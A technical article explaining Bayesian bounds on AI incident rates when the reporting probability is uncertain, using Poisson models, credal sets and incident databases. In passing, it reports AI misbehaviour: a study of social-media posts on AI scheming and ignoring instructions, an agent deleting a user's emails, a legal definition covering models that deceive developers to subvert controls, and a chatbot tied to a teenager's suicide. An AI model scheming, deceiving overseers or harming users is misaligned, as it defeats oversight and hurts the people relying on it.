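# Updating risk estimates when the chance of detecting or reporting an incident is known only as a range

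## Why a count of reported incidents does not give a rate

An incident record is a list of occasions on which a technology caused harm or came close to it. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have long kept such records, and several organisations now keep them for artificial intelligence. Estimating the *incident rate*, the true number of incidents per unit of use, from a record requires two more quantities. *Exposure* is the amount of use in which incidents could have happened, counted in miles, hours or conversations. The *detection rate* is the probability that an incident enters the record, which requires somebody to notice it, attribute it to the system and report it. For AI, the available evidence usually confines the detection rate to a wide range at best. Bayesian methods, which revise probabilities in the light of data, can use such a range to give an interval for the incident rate,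 though that interval can be wide.

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Human editors compile that database, largely from press reports. The OECD runs a monitor that collects incidents automatically from news in many languages. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326 a month, so it lists about as many in a month as the AI Incident Database does in a year. Duplicates explain some of the gap. Since both projects cover the whole world, the rest presumably comes from how widely each one searches and what it accepts as an incident.

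Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, argue that any raw count combines at least how readily people observe and report incidents, how much they use the systems, and how often harm occurs per unit of use. The AI Incident Database clearly shows the effect of observation and reporting. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes 148 entries added to the database between May and July 2026, including a cluster from Kosovo. Reports of manipulated media around the country's election had prompted Atherton to look closely at the local press and then work backward through older coverage. The cluster is partly a result of that search, and Atherton warns readers not to treat such concentrations as measures of how often harm occurred.

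Regulators that can legally require reports have the same problem. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, requires named companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance. NHTSA cautions that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one without such data because it learns of more of them. The companies do not have to state how many vehicles they operate or how far these travel, so the published counts are not adjusted for exposure either. The FDA, the US drug regulator, says of its own database of adverse events: "Rates of occurrence cannot be established with reports."

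### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose a shop buys a delivery robot from a factory with one good production line and one bad one. Robots from the good line fail on one trip in ten, and robots from the bad line fail on five trips in ten. Four in five robots come from the good line, so before the first trip the shop assigns a probability of 0.8 to having a good robot and 0.2 to having a bad one. These starting probabilities are called the *prior*.

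The robot fails on its first trip, which has probability 0.1 for a good robot and 0.5 for a bad one. These two numbers are the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed data as a function of the unknown quantity (here, the production line). They need not add up to 1, because they are probabilities of the same event under different hypotheses. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the matching likelihood, then rescales the products to add up to 1, which gives the *posterior* distribution. The products are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the good line and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for the bad one, so the probability of a bad robot rises from 0.2 to 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56.

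Only the ratio between the likelihoods matters. If both kinds of robot had failed on three trips in ten, the failure would not have changed the shop's probabilities. An observation that is equally probable under two hypotheses cannot distinguish between them, and this problem arises immediately with incident counts.

### A model of an incomplete count

For counts, the usual likelihood comes from the Poisson distribution. It gives the probability of each possible number of events when the events occur independently of one another at a steady average rate. If the average number is m, the probability of exactly k events is

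P(k) = mᵏ exp(−m) / k!

where exp(−m) is the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power −m, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k.

Write λ for the incident rate and E for the exposure, so that the average number of incidents is λE. Let each incident enter the record with probability d, independently of the others. The average number of reports is then λdE, and the reported count again follows a Poisson distribution. To see why, cut the exposure into slices so thin that no slice holds more than one incident. The chance that a slice contains an incident is λ times its length. The chance that it contains an incident that reaches the record is λd times its length. The slices remain independent of one another, so reports behave like events in their own right that occur at the rate λd. One can also do it by algebra: multiply the Poisson probability of N incidents by the probability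 that exactly k of those N reach the record, and add up over every N from k upward. The sum collapses to

P(k) = (λdE)ᵏ exp(−λdE) / k!

*A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2019) builds on this model to correct tuberculosis counts in Brazil, and traces its use in economics, criminology and the study of natural hazards. The paper adds that the number of unreported incidents also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean (1 − d)λE, whatever the number of reports. Someone who already knew λ and d would therefore learn nothing about the number of unreported incidents from the number of reports.

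The model does not account for false or duplicate reports, although NHTSA and the FDA both warn of duplicates, and the FDA adds that a report does not establish that the product caused the event. It also treats incidents as entering the record independently and with equal probability, whereas Atherton's search in Kosovo added a whole batch. Batches make counts more variable than the Poisson formula allows. A more elaborate model can correct these faults, but it adds unknowns and does not remove the difficulty described next.

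### The count depends on a product

This example is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. An AI system has been in use for 100 million hours. Exposure is measured in millions of hours, so E = 100. The record contains three reports of a certain kind of incident, so k = 3. Evidence from outside the record puts the detection rate, the share of incidents that reach the record, somewhere between 0.05 and 0.5.

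Three reports in 100 million hours is 0.03 reports per million hours. This figure estimates the incident rate only if every incident was recorded. Otherwise it estimates λd, the incident rate λ multiplied by the probability d that an incident is recorded, and many pairs of λ and d give the same product.

| Detection rate d | Incident rate λ | Average number of incidents | Average number of reports | Probability of exactly 3 reports |
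|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 6 | 3 | 0.224 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 10 | 3 | 0.224 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 30 | 3 | 0.224 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 60 | 3 | 0.224 |

The system in the bottom row is ten times as dangerous as the one in the top row, yet both rows give the same probability for every possible count of reported incidents, not just three. The probability of no reports, for instance, is 0.05 in each row. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) describes this as an ambiguity between many events with a low rate of reporting and few events with a high rate.

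Collecting more reports does not separate λ from d. After 10,000 units of exposure and 300 reports, an analyst would know λd to within about 12 percent either way, but all four rows would still fit equally well. *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026), a study of how new words spread, derives the same result for word counts, where the intensity of a word's use and the probability of detecting it enter the likelihood only as a product. The likelihood is therefore exactly flat along the line of pairs with the same product, which the paper distinguishes from a shortage of data, where the likelihood is nearly flat and more data will give it a peak. Some richer models avoid the problem by using patterns that the plain counting model lacks. *Modelling Under-Reported Data* (Slater and Bebeziqi, 2025) shows that where each case leads to further cases, as in an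 epidemic, the pattern of counts over time can carry information about reporting.

### One likelihood for each detection rate

If d were known to be 0.5, there would be a single likelihood function for λ, with its peak at k/(dE) = 3/(0.5 × 100) = 0.06. If d were known to be 0.05, the curve would have the same height but be stretched tenfold along the λ axis, with its peak at 0.6. If d is known only to lie between 0.05 and 0.5, each value in that range gives its own curve, and together the curves make up a *set of likelihoods*.

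The curves in the set can differ so much that the same three reports support a rate of 0.6 under one value of d and nearly rule it out under another. With d = 0.05, a rate of 0.6 fits the three reports better than any other rate does. With d = 0.5, the same rate implies an average of 30 reports, and the probability of finding only three is about four in ten billion.

Bracher and Held (2020) treat disease surveillance counts similarly in *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models*. They take the reporting probability from outside knowledge, compute an approximate likelihood for that value, and then vary the value to see how much the estimates change.

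Averaging over the detection range would avoid the whole set, but the result depends on which quantity the probability is spread evenly over. An even spread over d gives a probability of 0.11 that fewer than one incident in ten reaches the record. An even spread over 1/d, the average number of incidents behind each report, which runs from 2 to 20, gives a probability of 0.56. Both choices look like neutral ways to express ignorance, and the count cannot show which is right because it provides information only about the product of d and the incident rate.

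When outside evidence supports a distribution for d, an analyst should use it. Stoner and colleagues could draw on estimates from studies of the detection rate for tuberculosis in Brazil, which were 91, 84 and 87 percent for 2012 to 2014. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) also uses outside information on the frequency of assaults and the rate of reporting. In the invented example, the analyst has only the two ends of the range, so any distribution between them would be a guess.

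### Chance, and the choice of a prior

The count also varies by chance, independently of the uncertainty about d. If d is 0.5 and λ is 0.06, giving an average of three reports per period, about 5 percent of periods will have no reports and about 8 percent will have six or more. More exposure reduces this problem because random variation shrinks relative to the count as the count grows.

Two experts can also disagree about the prior for λ while agreeing on the likelihood. If they know d, their posteriors converge as exposure grows, provided neither prior ruled out the true rate. If they know only a range for d, their posteriors still converge for each value in the range, but the rate they converge on depends on that value. With enough data, the experts would agree with each other but still not know the incident rate.

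The experts in the example have gamma priors for the incident rate λ, with shape 1 and a rate b that can be any number from 1 to 100. A gamma distribution spreads probability over the positive numbers. Its shape determines the form of the curve, and its rate determines how quickly the curve tails off. (The rate b is a setting of the prior and is separate from the incident rate λ.) The mean is the shape divided by the rate, so the experts' prior means range from 0.01 to 1. With shape 1, the curve is b exp(−bλ), which is highest at zero and falls steadily as λ increases.

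An expert with b = 100 has a mean of 0.01 incidents per million hours, or one incident over the full 100 million hours of use. An expert with b = 1 has a mean of 1 per million hours, or 100 incidents over the same use. Every value of b between 1 and 100 is also admissible, and together these priors form a *set of priors*, also called a credal set. Before anyone looks at the record, the expected number of reports therefore ranges from 0.05 (b = 100 with d = 0.05) to 50 (b = 1 with d = 0.5). The gamma form is convenient because a gamma prior multiplied by a Poisson likelihood gives another gamma distribution, so one can do the updating by hand.

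## Setting a range for how many AI incidents get reported

The invented example used an assumed detection range of 0.05 to 0.5, but an analyst with a real incident record has to construct the range. Analysts usually do this by tracing the steps between an incident happening and its entry in a database, and estimating what share of incidents could be lost at each step.

Mengesha and colleagues divide this path into six stages. First, somebody has to notice the harm. (They call this stage detection, but it is called noticing here because the detection rate covers all six stages.) Somebody then has to attribute the harm to an AI system, make a record that survives, and get that record to a person or outlet that reports it. Finally, a database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. One of their examples of an incident that rarely gets through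 is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises residents of certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern. An incident in which a US chatbot's shocking output goes viral and draws a public statement from its maker will probably pass every stage.

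### Multiplying the stages

The detection rate is the product of six probabilities. Each is the chance that an incident passes one stage, given that it passed the earlier ones. Multiplying the six lowest values gives the lowest detection rate, and multiplying the six highest gives the highest. The stage ranges below are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Stage | Range for this stage | Range for all stages so far | Spread so far |
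|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 2 |
| Attribution | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.24 to 0.72 | 3 |
| Recording | 0.8 to 1 | 0.19 to 0.72 | 3.8 |
| Disclosure | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.077 to 0.58 | 7.5 |
| Capture by the database | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.054 to 0.52 | 9.6 |
| Fit with its scope | 0.9 to 1 | 0.048 to 0.52 | 10.7 |

The spread is the upper end divided by the lower end. The range in the last row rounds to the 0.05 to 0.5 used in the running example. Each stage is uncertain by at most a factor of two, but together they make the detection rate uncertain by a factor of almost eleven. If all six stages were uncertain by a factor of two, the spread would be 64, and with a factor of three it would be 729. To keep the spread down to 10, an analyst has to know the typical stage to within a factor of about 1.5, which is hard when most of the stage ranges are expert guesses.

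Multiplying the probabilities works only if each one is conditional on the earlier stages. Suppose half of all incidents are dramatic and pass both noticing and disclosure with probability 0.9 each, while the other half are subtle and pass each with probability 0.1. Averaged over all incidents, each stage has a rate of 0.5, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But the share that passes both stages is half of 0.81 plus half of 0.01, or 0.41. Multiplying the averages gives too low a figure here because the incidents that people notice are mostly the ones they also disclose. It can also give too high a figure, for example if companies monitor most closely the products they are least willing to talk about. If half of incidents have a noticing rate of 0.9 and a disclosure rate of 0.1, and the other half have the reverse, only 0.09 of incidents pass both stages.

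An analyst who knows only the average rate at each stage, and not how the stages overlap, has to allow for the most extreme overlap in either direction. The detection rate cannot exceed the smallest stage rate, and it can be zero whenever the shares lost at the separate stages add up to one or more. If the ranges in the table are read as average rates of this kind, they would give a detection rate anywhere from 0 to 0.8. It is therefore worth asking experts what share of incidents leave a record once somebody has noticed them and traced them to an AI system.

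The noticing rate and the disclosure rate can also depend on each other. If people notice very few incidents, those few are probably the most serious, which people also report most readily. The lowest noticing rate and the lowest disclosure rate might then be unable to occur together. An analyst can exclude that combination and get a narrower range, but only with evidence for the link.

### What the main sources catch and miss

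The AI Incident Database relies on contributors to submit reports. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, 84 percent of them from 123 named people, who mostly came across an article rather than searching for one. The database therefore favours incidents that the press, especially the English-language press, finds dramatic. It misses slow and diffuse harms, along with anything its contributors did not happen to read. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study of how to insure AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) say that public attention to AI brings in more reports, but that each incident attracts less coverage as AI becomes routine. They suspect that under-reporting heavily outweighs the effect of attention.

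A detection rate also depends on what counts as one incident. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud. An editor can record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. A database may therefore contain nearly all events of some kind but have separate entries for almost none of the people harmed, so an analyst has to decide what to count before setting the range.

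For the OECD monitor's automatic collection, a news platform supplies clusters of articles, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated material. This should help at the capture stage, but the monitor still depends on what the press chooses to cover. It also overcounts. The software processes news in a rolling four-day window, so a later article can cause an old incident to be counted again, and some stories about general patterns are counted as single events.

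Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched posts on X rather than press reports. They looked for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its users or developers did not intend, and for related behaviour such as ignoring explicit instructions. Between October 2025 and March 2026 they collected 3.4 million posts that matched their search terms and contained an image or a link to a shared chat. One language model discarded most of these. A second scored the rest for credible evidence, and 895 posts passed, describing 698 separate incidents. The AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of them. The people who post these reports are disproportionately technology professionals and enthusiasts, so the collection over-represents coding agents and striking failures. It misses incidents that employees cannot disclose because of confidentiality,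 incidents that users do not recognise, and incidents reported only on other platforms.

Companies know more than anyone about their own systems but publish little of it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents from public databases with companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies had reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7 percent. The share is presumably lower for all incidents, since these 1,901 had already reached a public database. The sample of companies also leaves out private ones such as OpenAI, which the study links to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

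Some developers also publish counts of banned accounts and removed content. Trout and colleagues warn that these counts grow when a company spends more on finding violations, and that they mix harms that happened with harms the company prevented. A single clean-up can also make up most of a count. When OpenAI withdrew a feature that made shared chats discoverable, the removals accounted for over 80 percent of the moderation actions it took on its own initiative in 2024. Similarly, *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed agent failures, notes that companies with well-developed disclosure programmes are more visible, which can make them look more dangerous than less open companies.

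Even a company's internal log is incomplete. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. A log that relied on the monitors alone could have missed more than a third of these incidents, and even a log that used both sources would omit any that neither people nor monitors reported.

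All of these studies start from recorded incidents, so they can't show what share of all incidents their sources contain. They help an analyst decide which stages need a range with a low lower end, but not how low it should be. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true rate of scheming-related behaviour is almost certainly higher than the rate in their data, and that nobody can determine how much higher without the developers' internal monitoring data.

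### What the law requires companies to report

A legal duty to report mainly affects the disclosure stage. If it raised the table's range for that stage to between 0.95 and 1 and left the other stages unchanged, the detection range would become about 0.11 to 0.65, and the spread would fall from 10.7 to below 6. However, existing duties cover few incidents.

| Duty | Who must report | What they must report | When it applies |
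|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | High-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | From January 2027 |

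The EU act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this definition leaves out near misses. Article 73 gives providers two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for the rest.

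California's definition is narrower than the EU's in most respects. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, but it covers loss of control of a model, and theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), only if death or injury results. It is broader in one respect, because a developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to subvert its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no harm has occurred. Developers have fifteen days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's legislature first tied its definition to 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage, then amended the act to adopt California's definition.

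An amendment to the EU AI Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, which had been due on 2 August 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the act's own list of uses and on 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under existing EU product legislation. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment and education among the listed uses. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still shows the old date for the reporting duty itself, but that duty binds only providers of high-risk systems, so an analyst should not count on a steady flow of reports before December 2027. Listed systems already on the market by then will come under the high-risk requirements only if their providers substantially modify them, though systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline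 in 2030.

These duties add little to the public record. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither the EU act nor the two state laws require the reports to be made public. An official who receives the reports has a separate record with its own detection range. The chance of disclosure to that official may be close to 1, but the company must first notice the incident and attribute it.

### Borrowing a range from another field

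Where direct evidence is missing, analysts often use figures from a field where researchers have studied under-reporting. The best-known figures are for drug side effects. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found a median under-reporting rate of 94 percent, with the middle half of the estimates between 82 and 98 percent. The corresponding detection rates have a median of 0.06 and a middle half from 0.02 to 0.18.

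In the running example, which has 0.03 reports per million hours, the borrowed range would put the incident rate between 0.03/0.18 = 0.17 and 0.03/0.02 = 1.5 per million hours. The analyst's own range gave 0.06 to 0.6. The two results overlap, but the upper limit from the borrowed range is 2.5 times as high. The borrowed range also leaves out half of the drug estimates by construction.

How well the drug figures apply to AI depends on how closely the stages match. A doctor who suspects a side effect can examine the patient, check the list of prescriptions, and send the regulator a standard form. Most people harmed by an AI system have nothing comparable and may not know that a system was involved, which suggests a lower detection rate for AI. On the other hand, a chatbot user often has a complete transcript and can publish it within a minute, and a strange AI failure is more newsworthy than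 a known side effect. These differences have opposite effects, and nobody has measured how large either is, so the drug figures cannot serve as firm limits for AI.

The medical estimates are more useful as a check on overconfidence. Medicine has had reporting schemes for decades, yet the middle half of its estimates still spans a factor of nine. An analyst who claims to know the detection rate for AI incidents more precisely than that should be able to justify the extra precision.

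Borrowed figures can also measure the wrong stage. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which combines aviation-safety records from many countries, cites a finding that only 57 percent of 269 commercial air accidents between 2018 and 2023 had a published final report. That figure measures how often investigators finished and published their work on accidents that were already listed, so it would be a mistake to use 0.57 as a detection rate. The same paper cites interviews in which pilots operating in Greece said that fear of blame and worry about their careers keep incidents out of reports. The same concerns could plausibly reduce reporting by employees of AI companies, but the paper gives no number for the size of this effect.

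### Separate ranges for different harms

A single detection rate for all incidents is an average that depends on the mix of grave and minor ones. Suppose a system causes 10 grave incidents and 990 minor ones, and the record includes 60 percent of the grave incidents and 1 percent of the minor ones. It will contain about 16 entries, six of them grave, for an overall detection rate of 0.016. An analyst who divided the six grave entries by that rate would estimate about 380 grave incidents instead of 10. The overall rate would also rise if minor incidents became rarer, even if reporting habits stayed the same.

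Severe incidents are often more likely to be reported, but not always. In the general-practice studies that allowed the comparison, Hazell and Shakir found median under-reporting of 95 percent for all side effects and 80 percent for serious ones, so serious side effects were four times as likely to be reported as side effects overall. In hospital studies, under-reporting of serious side effects was still about 95 percent.

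The type of harm matters at least as much. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether company filings named the kind of risk behind each incident, either before or after it happened. The filings did so for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and damage to the information ecosystem. These figures show that the same companies treat different harms very differently, but they can't be used as detection rates because they measure warnings about a kind of risk, not reports of incidents.

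Some harms are inherently hard to notice. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no clear case of a model whose stated reasoning differed from its real reasoning, and suggest that such cases may be too subtle for users to spot. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of incidents involving children, describes a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. It notes that no single message in such an exchange has to cross a safety threshold. Without the death, those months of dependency would probably not have been recorded anywhere.

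The drawback of separate ranges is that each category has fewer reports and needs its own evidence. The running example avoids this problem by counting only one kind of incident.

### False and duplicate reports

So far, every report has stood for a real incident. Let f be the number of false reports per unit of exposure, meaning reports of events that did not happen or that the AI system did not cause. The average number of reports is then

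(λd + f)E

If the false-report rate f is 0.03 per million hours, 100 million hours produce three false reports on average. With an incident rate of zero, the probability of exactly three reports is then 0.224, the same as in every row of the table in the previous section. False reports alone can therefore account for all three reports, whatever the detection rate. If f is 0.01, false reports account for one report on average, which leaves 0.02 reports per million hours to attribute to real incidents. The best-fitting incident rate is then between 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 per million hours, depending on the detection rate.

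Duplicates multiply the count instead of adding to it. If each recorded incident produces r entries on average, the average number of entries is λdrE, and an analyst who ignores r will overestimate the incident rate by a factor of r. In the X data, 895 credible posts described 698 incidents, so r is about 1.3. The posts were spread very unevenly across incidents, with one, in which an agent deleted a user's emails, accounting for 112. For news monitors, r can be much larger. In a case study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues reduced 77 matching OECD entries for 2025 to three individual cases by removing duplicates and general stories.

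Stricter screening lowers both f and d. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told their scoring model to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt and to assume the cause was an ordinary error unless the evidence pointed to scheming. Such rules exclude faked screenshots and exaggerated stories, but they inevitably exclude some real incidents too. An analyst who uses a strictly screened record should therefore lower the range for d.

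With only three reports, the simplest remedy is to investigate each one, but this is not always possible. The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an "alleged" harm or near harm, and public accounts often lack the technical detail needed to establish the cause. If the analyst can confirm only one report but cannot dismiss the other two, the number of genuine reports lies between one and three. The simple estimate of the incident rate then runs from 1/(0.5 × 100) = 0.02 to 3/(0.05 × 100) = 0.6, and the ratio of its upper end to its lower end grows from 10 to 30.

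Mengesha and colleagues argue that, because under-reporting is so common, even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound on most forms of harm. This is plausible for large categories in which most incidents go unrecorded, but the argument is much weaker for a count of three, because two mistaken entries would change the result by a factor of three.

### When the range is too wide to use

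Mengesha and colleagues also specify when an analyst should give no estimate. If no public data support even a rough figure for the total amount of harm or exposure, experts have to supply a plausible range. If that range spans more than two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100), or if the experts cannot agree, the analyst should report that the evidence does not support an estimate, which Mengesha and colleagues regard as a finding in its own right.

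The rule also applies to the detection range, because a hundredfold range for d produces a hundredfold range for the incident rate estimated from the same genuine reports. With six stages, the range for d reaches that limit when each stage's upper bound is about 2.2 times its lower bound. Many kinds of AI harm will exceed the limit, particularly diffuse harms for which nobody can estimate the chance of someone noticing to within a factor of ten.

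The factor of 100 is a convention that doesn't account for how the estimate will be used. A range from 0.0001 to 0.05 incidents per million hours exceeds it, but a regulator prepared to tolerate 0.1 could still reach a decision because the whole range is below that limit. A range from 0.05 to 0.5 spans only a factor of 10, but would leave the same regulator undecided because the limit falls inside it. It therefore makes sense to publish both ends of the range even when it is too wide for a single estimate under the rule.

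The running example has a spread of 10 if the analyst has confirmed that all three reports are genuine and separate. If a false-report rate of 0.03 remains possible, the lower end of the estimate is zero, so the spread is not finite.

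## Updating with a set of likelihoods, step by step

Bayes' rule turns one prior and one likelihood into one posterior distribution. The running example has a set of gamma priors, one for every b from 1 to 100, and a set of likelihoods, one for every detection rate d from 0.05 to 0.5. Under the *generalized Bayes rule*, the analyst updates every prior with every likelihood and reports the lowest and highest results as the posterior bounds. Peter Walley set out the theory behind this rule in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). A survey, *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026), describes the procedure for a set of priors and a single likelihood, in which the analyst updates each prior by Bayes' rule and the results form a new set. With a set of likelihoods, the analyst repeats this for every value of d.

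The name can mislead because "generalised Bayes" also refers to a different idea. Much of the work that *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) reviews under that heading replaces the likelihood with a loss function or a similar criterion.

Let p be a prior for the incident rate λ, let L_d(λ) be the likelihood of the record when the detection rate is d, and let A be a statement about λ, such as "λ is above 0.1". For one prior and one detection rate, Bayes' rule gives

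P(A | k) = ∫_A L_d(λ) p(λ) dλ / ∫ L_d(λ) p(λ) dλ

The top integral covers only the values of λ for which A is true, and the bottom one covers all values. The lower bound is the smallest value of this ratio over all priors and detection rates in the sets, and the upper bound is the largest. For the posterior mean, the top integral covers all values of λ and has an extra factor λ inside. The same p and d must always appear in both integrals. Most of the difficulties and disagreements described below come from breaking that requirement.

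Every combination must also give the observed record a probability above zero, or the ratio is undefined. In the running example, the probability of exactly three reports is b(dE)³/(b + dE)⁴. It ranges from about 0.0001, for b = 100 and d = 0.05, to about 0.105, so the rule applies.

### Computing the bounds

The first step is to multiply the prior, b exp(−bλ), by the likelihood, (λdE)³ exp(−λdE)/3!. Factors without λ disappear when the result is rescaled, which leaves

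λ³ exp(−(b + dE)λ)

This is a gamma distribution with shape 4 and rate b + dE. For a general count k the shape is 1 + k, and the posterior mean is

(1 + k)/(b + dE)

In this formula, the prior counts as one incident in b million hours of perfectly recorded use. The record adds k incidents in dE million hours. For example, 100 million hours with a detection rate of 0.05 count as 5 million hours of perfect recording. The posterior mean is total incidents divided by total hours.

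The second step is to find the highest and lowest means. Raising either b or d increases the denominator and so lowers the mean, whatever the value of the other. If the possible pairs (b, d) form a rectangle, the mean is therefore highest at the corner where b and d are both lowest, and lowest at the corner where both are highest.

| b | d | b + dE | Posterior mean | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
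| 1 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.67 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 51 | 0.078 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 105 | 0.038 | 0.074 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 150 | 0.027 | 0.052 |

Before the data, the prior means ran from 0.01 to 1 incidents per million hours, so the upper bound was 100 times the lower. After three reports, the posterior means run from 4/150 = 0.027 to 4/6 = 0.67, and the upper bound is 25 times the lower. The reports have therefore reduced the ratio between the bounds by a factor of four, even though nobody knows the detection rate to within a factor of ten.

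The two sources of uncertainty interact. The choice of d changes the mean by a factor of 8.5 for an expert with b = 1, but by a factor of only 1.4 for an expert with b = 100, whose prior outweighs the record in any case. The two experts' means differ by a factor of 2.9 if d is 0.5 and by a factor of 17.5 if d is 0.05, because the record counts for fewer hours when detection is poor and so does less to bring their estimates together.

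An analyst who assumed that every incident was reported would set d = 1 and get means from 4/200 = 0.020 to 4/101 = 0.040. This range spans only a factor of two, but that precision comes entirely from a detection rate that the evidence has ruled out. If the true detection rate were 0.05 and the true incident rate 0.6, three reports would be unremarkable, and the analyst's highest estimate would be too low by a factor of fifteen.

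The interval's bounds are the lowest and highest estimates in the set. The method assigns no probabilities to the estimates in the set, so the result gives no reason to treat values near the middle of the interval as more probable than values near its ends.

### An upper limit, and a threshold

A safety decision often depends less on the mean than on how high the rate could plausibly be. The 95 percent upper limit is the value that λ stays below with posterior probability 0.95. For a gamma distribution with shape 4 and rate 1 it is 7.754, a number that any statistics package will supply. For rate b + dE it is

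7.754/(b + dE)

This limit also falls as b or d rises, so its bounds are at the same two corners, 7.754/150 = 0.052 and 7.754/6 = 1.29 per million hours. The cautious figure to publish is 1.29, because the probability that the rate is below it is at least 0.95 for every prior and detection rate in the sets. Treating reporting as complete would have given a highest limit of 7.754/101 = 0.077, lower by a factor of seventeen.

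The same steps work for the probability that λ exceeds a threshold. For a threshold of 0.1, the posterior probability is 0.0002 at one corner and 0.997 at the other. The three reports narrowed the bounds on the mean, but a regulator would learn almost nothing from them about whether the rate was above 0.1.

### When the extremes are not at the corners

The shortcut works when the quantity of interest moves in only one direction as b rises, and in only one direction as d rises. The probability that λ lies between 0.05 and 0.2 does not meet this condition. It rises and then falls as b + dE grows, because the posterior can be concentrated either above or below that range. The corners give 0.034, 0.74, 0.23 and 0.059, in the order of the table, so an analyst who checked only the corners would report an upper bound of 0.74. The true maximum is 0.82, where b + dE is about 37, for instance at b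 = 10 and d = 0.27.

In this example the posterior depends on b and d only through the sum b + dE, so the analyst only needs to search over values of that sum from 6 to 150. In richer models the analyst has to run the update on a grid of priors and detection rates, or use a numerical optimiser. A grid can miss the true extremes but cannot go beyond them, so any error makes the interval too narrow. Analysts usually refine the grid until the bounds stop changing.

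The corners can also give the wrong bounds if some combinations of b and d are impossible, because the rectangle assumes that every b can go with every d. If the evidence for a low detection rate also counted against the prior with b = 1, the corner with a mean of 0.67 would drop out, and the upper bound would come from the edge of the remaining region.

### A bound that does not need the search

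Caprio, Sale and colleagues (2023), in *A Novel Bayes' Theorem for Upper Probabilities*, give a formula that avoids going through all the combinations. It extends a 1990 theorem by Larry Wasserman and Joseph Kadane, who allowed a set of priors but only one likelihood. At each value of λ, take the highest likelihood that any member of the set gives, and call the resulting curve H(λ). Take the lowest in the same way, and call it G(λ). Then

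upper bound for A ≤ U/(U + V)

where U is the largest value of ∫ H(λ) p(λ) dλ over the region where A is true, and V is the smallest value of ∫ G(λ) p(λ) dλ over the region where A is false. Both extremes are over the set of priors. The reasoning is short. A posterior probability has the form u/(u + v), where u is the weight on A and v the weight on its opposite. It grows with u and shrinks with v, so pushing u as high and v as low as they will go cannot give too small an answer. For the lower bound, one applies the formula to "not A" and subtracts the result from 1.

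Caprio and colleagues state that the inequality becomes an equality when the upper probability of the prior set is *concave*. Write Q(A) for the highest probability that any prior in the set gives to A. Concavity means that for any two statements A and B,

Q(A or B) ≤ Q(A) + Q(B) − Q(A and B)

One set with this property contains every mixture that gives weight 1 − ε to a fixed prior and weight ε to any distribution. Under the theorem's conditions, updating preserves concavity, so one can apply the formula again to the next batch of data.

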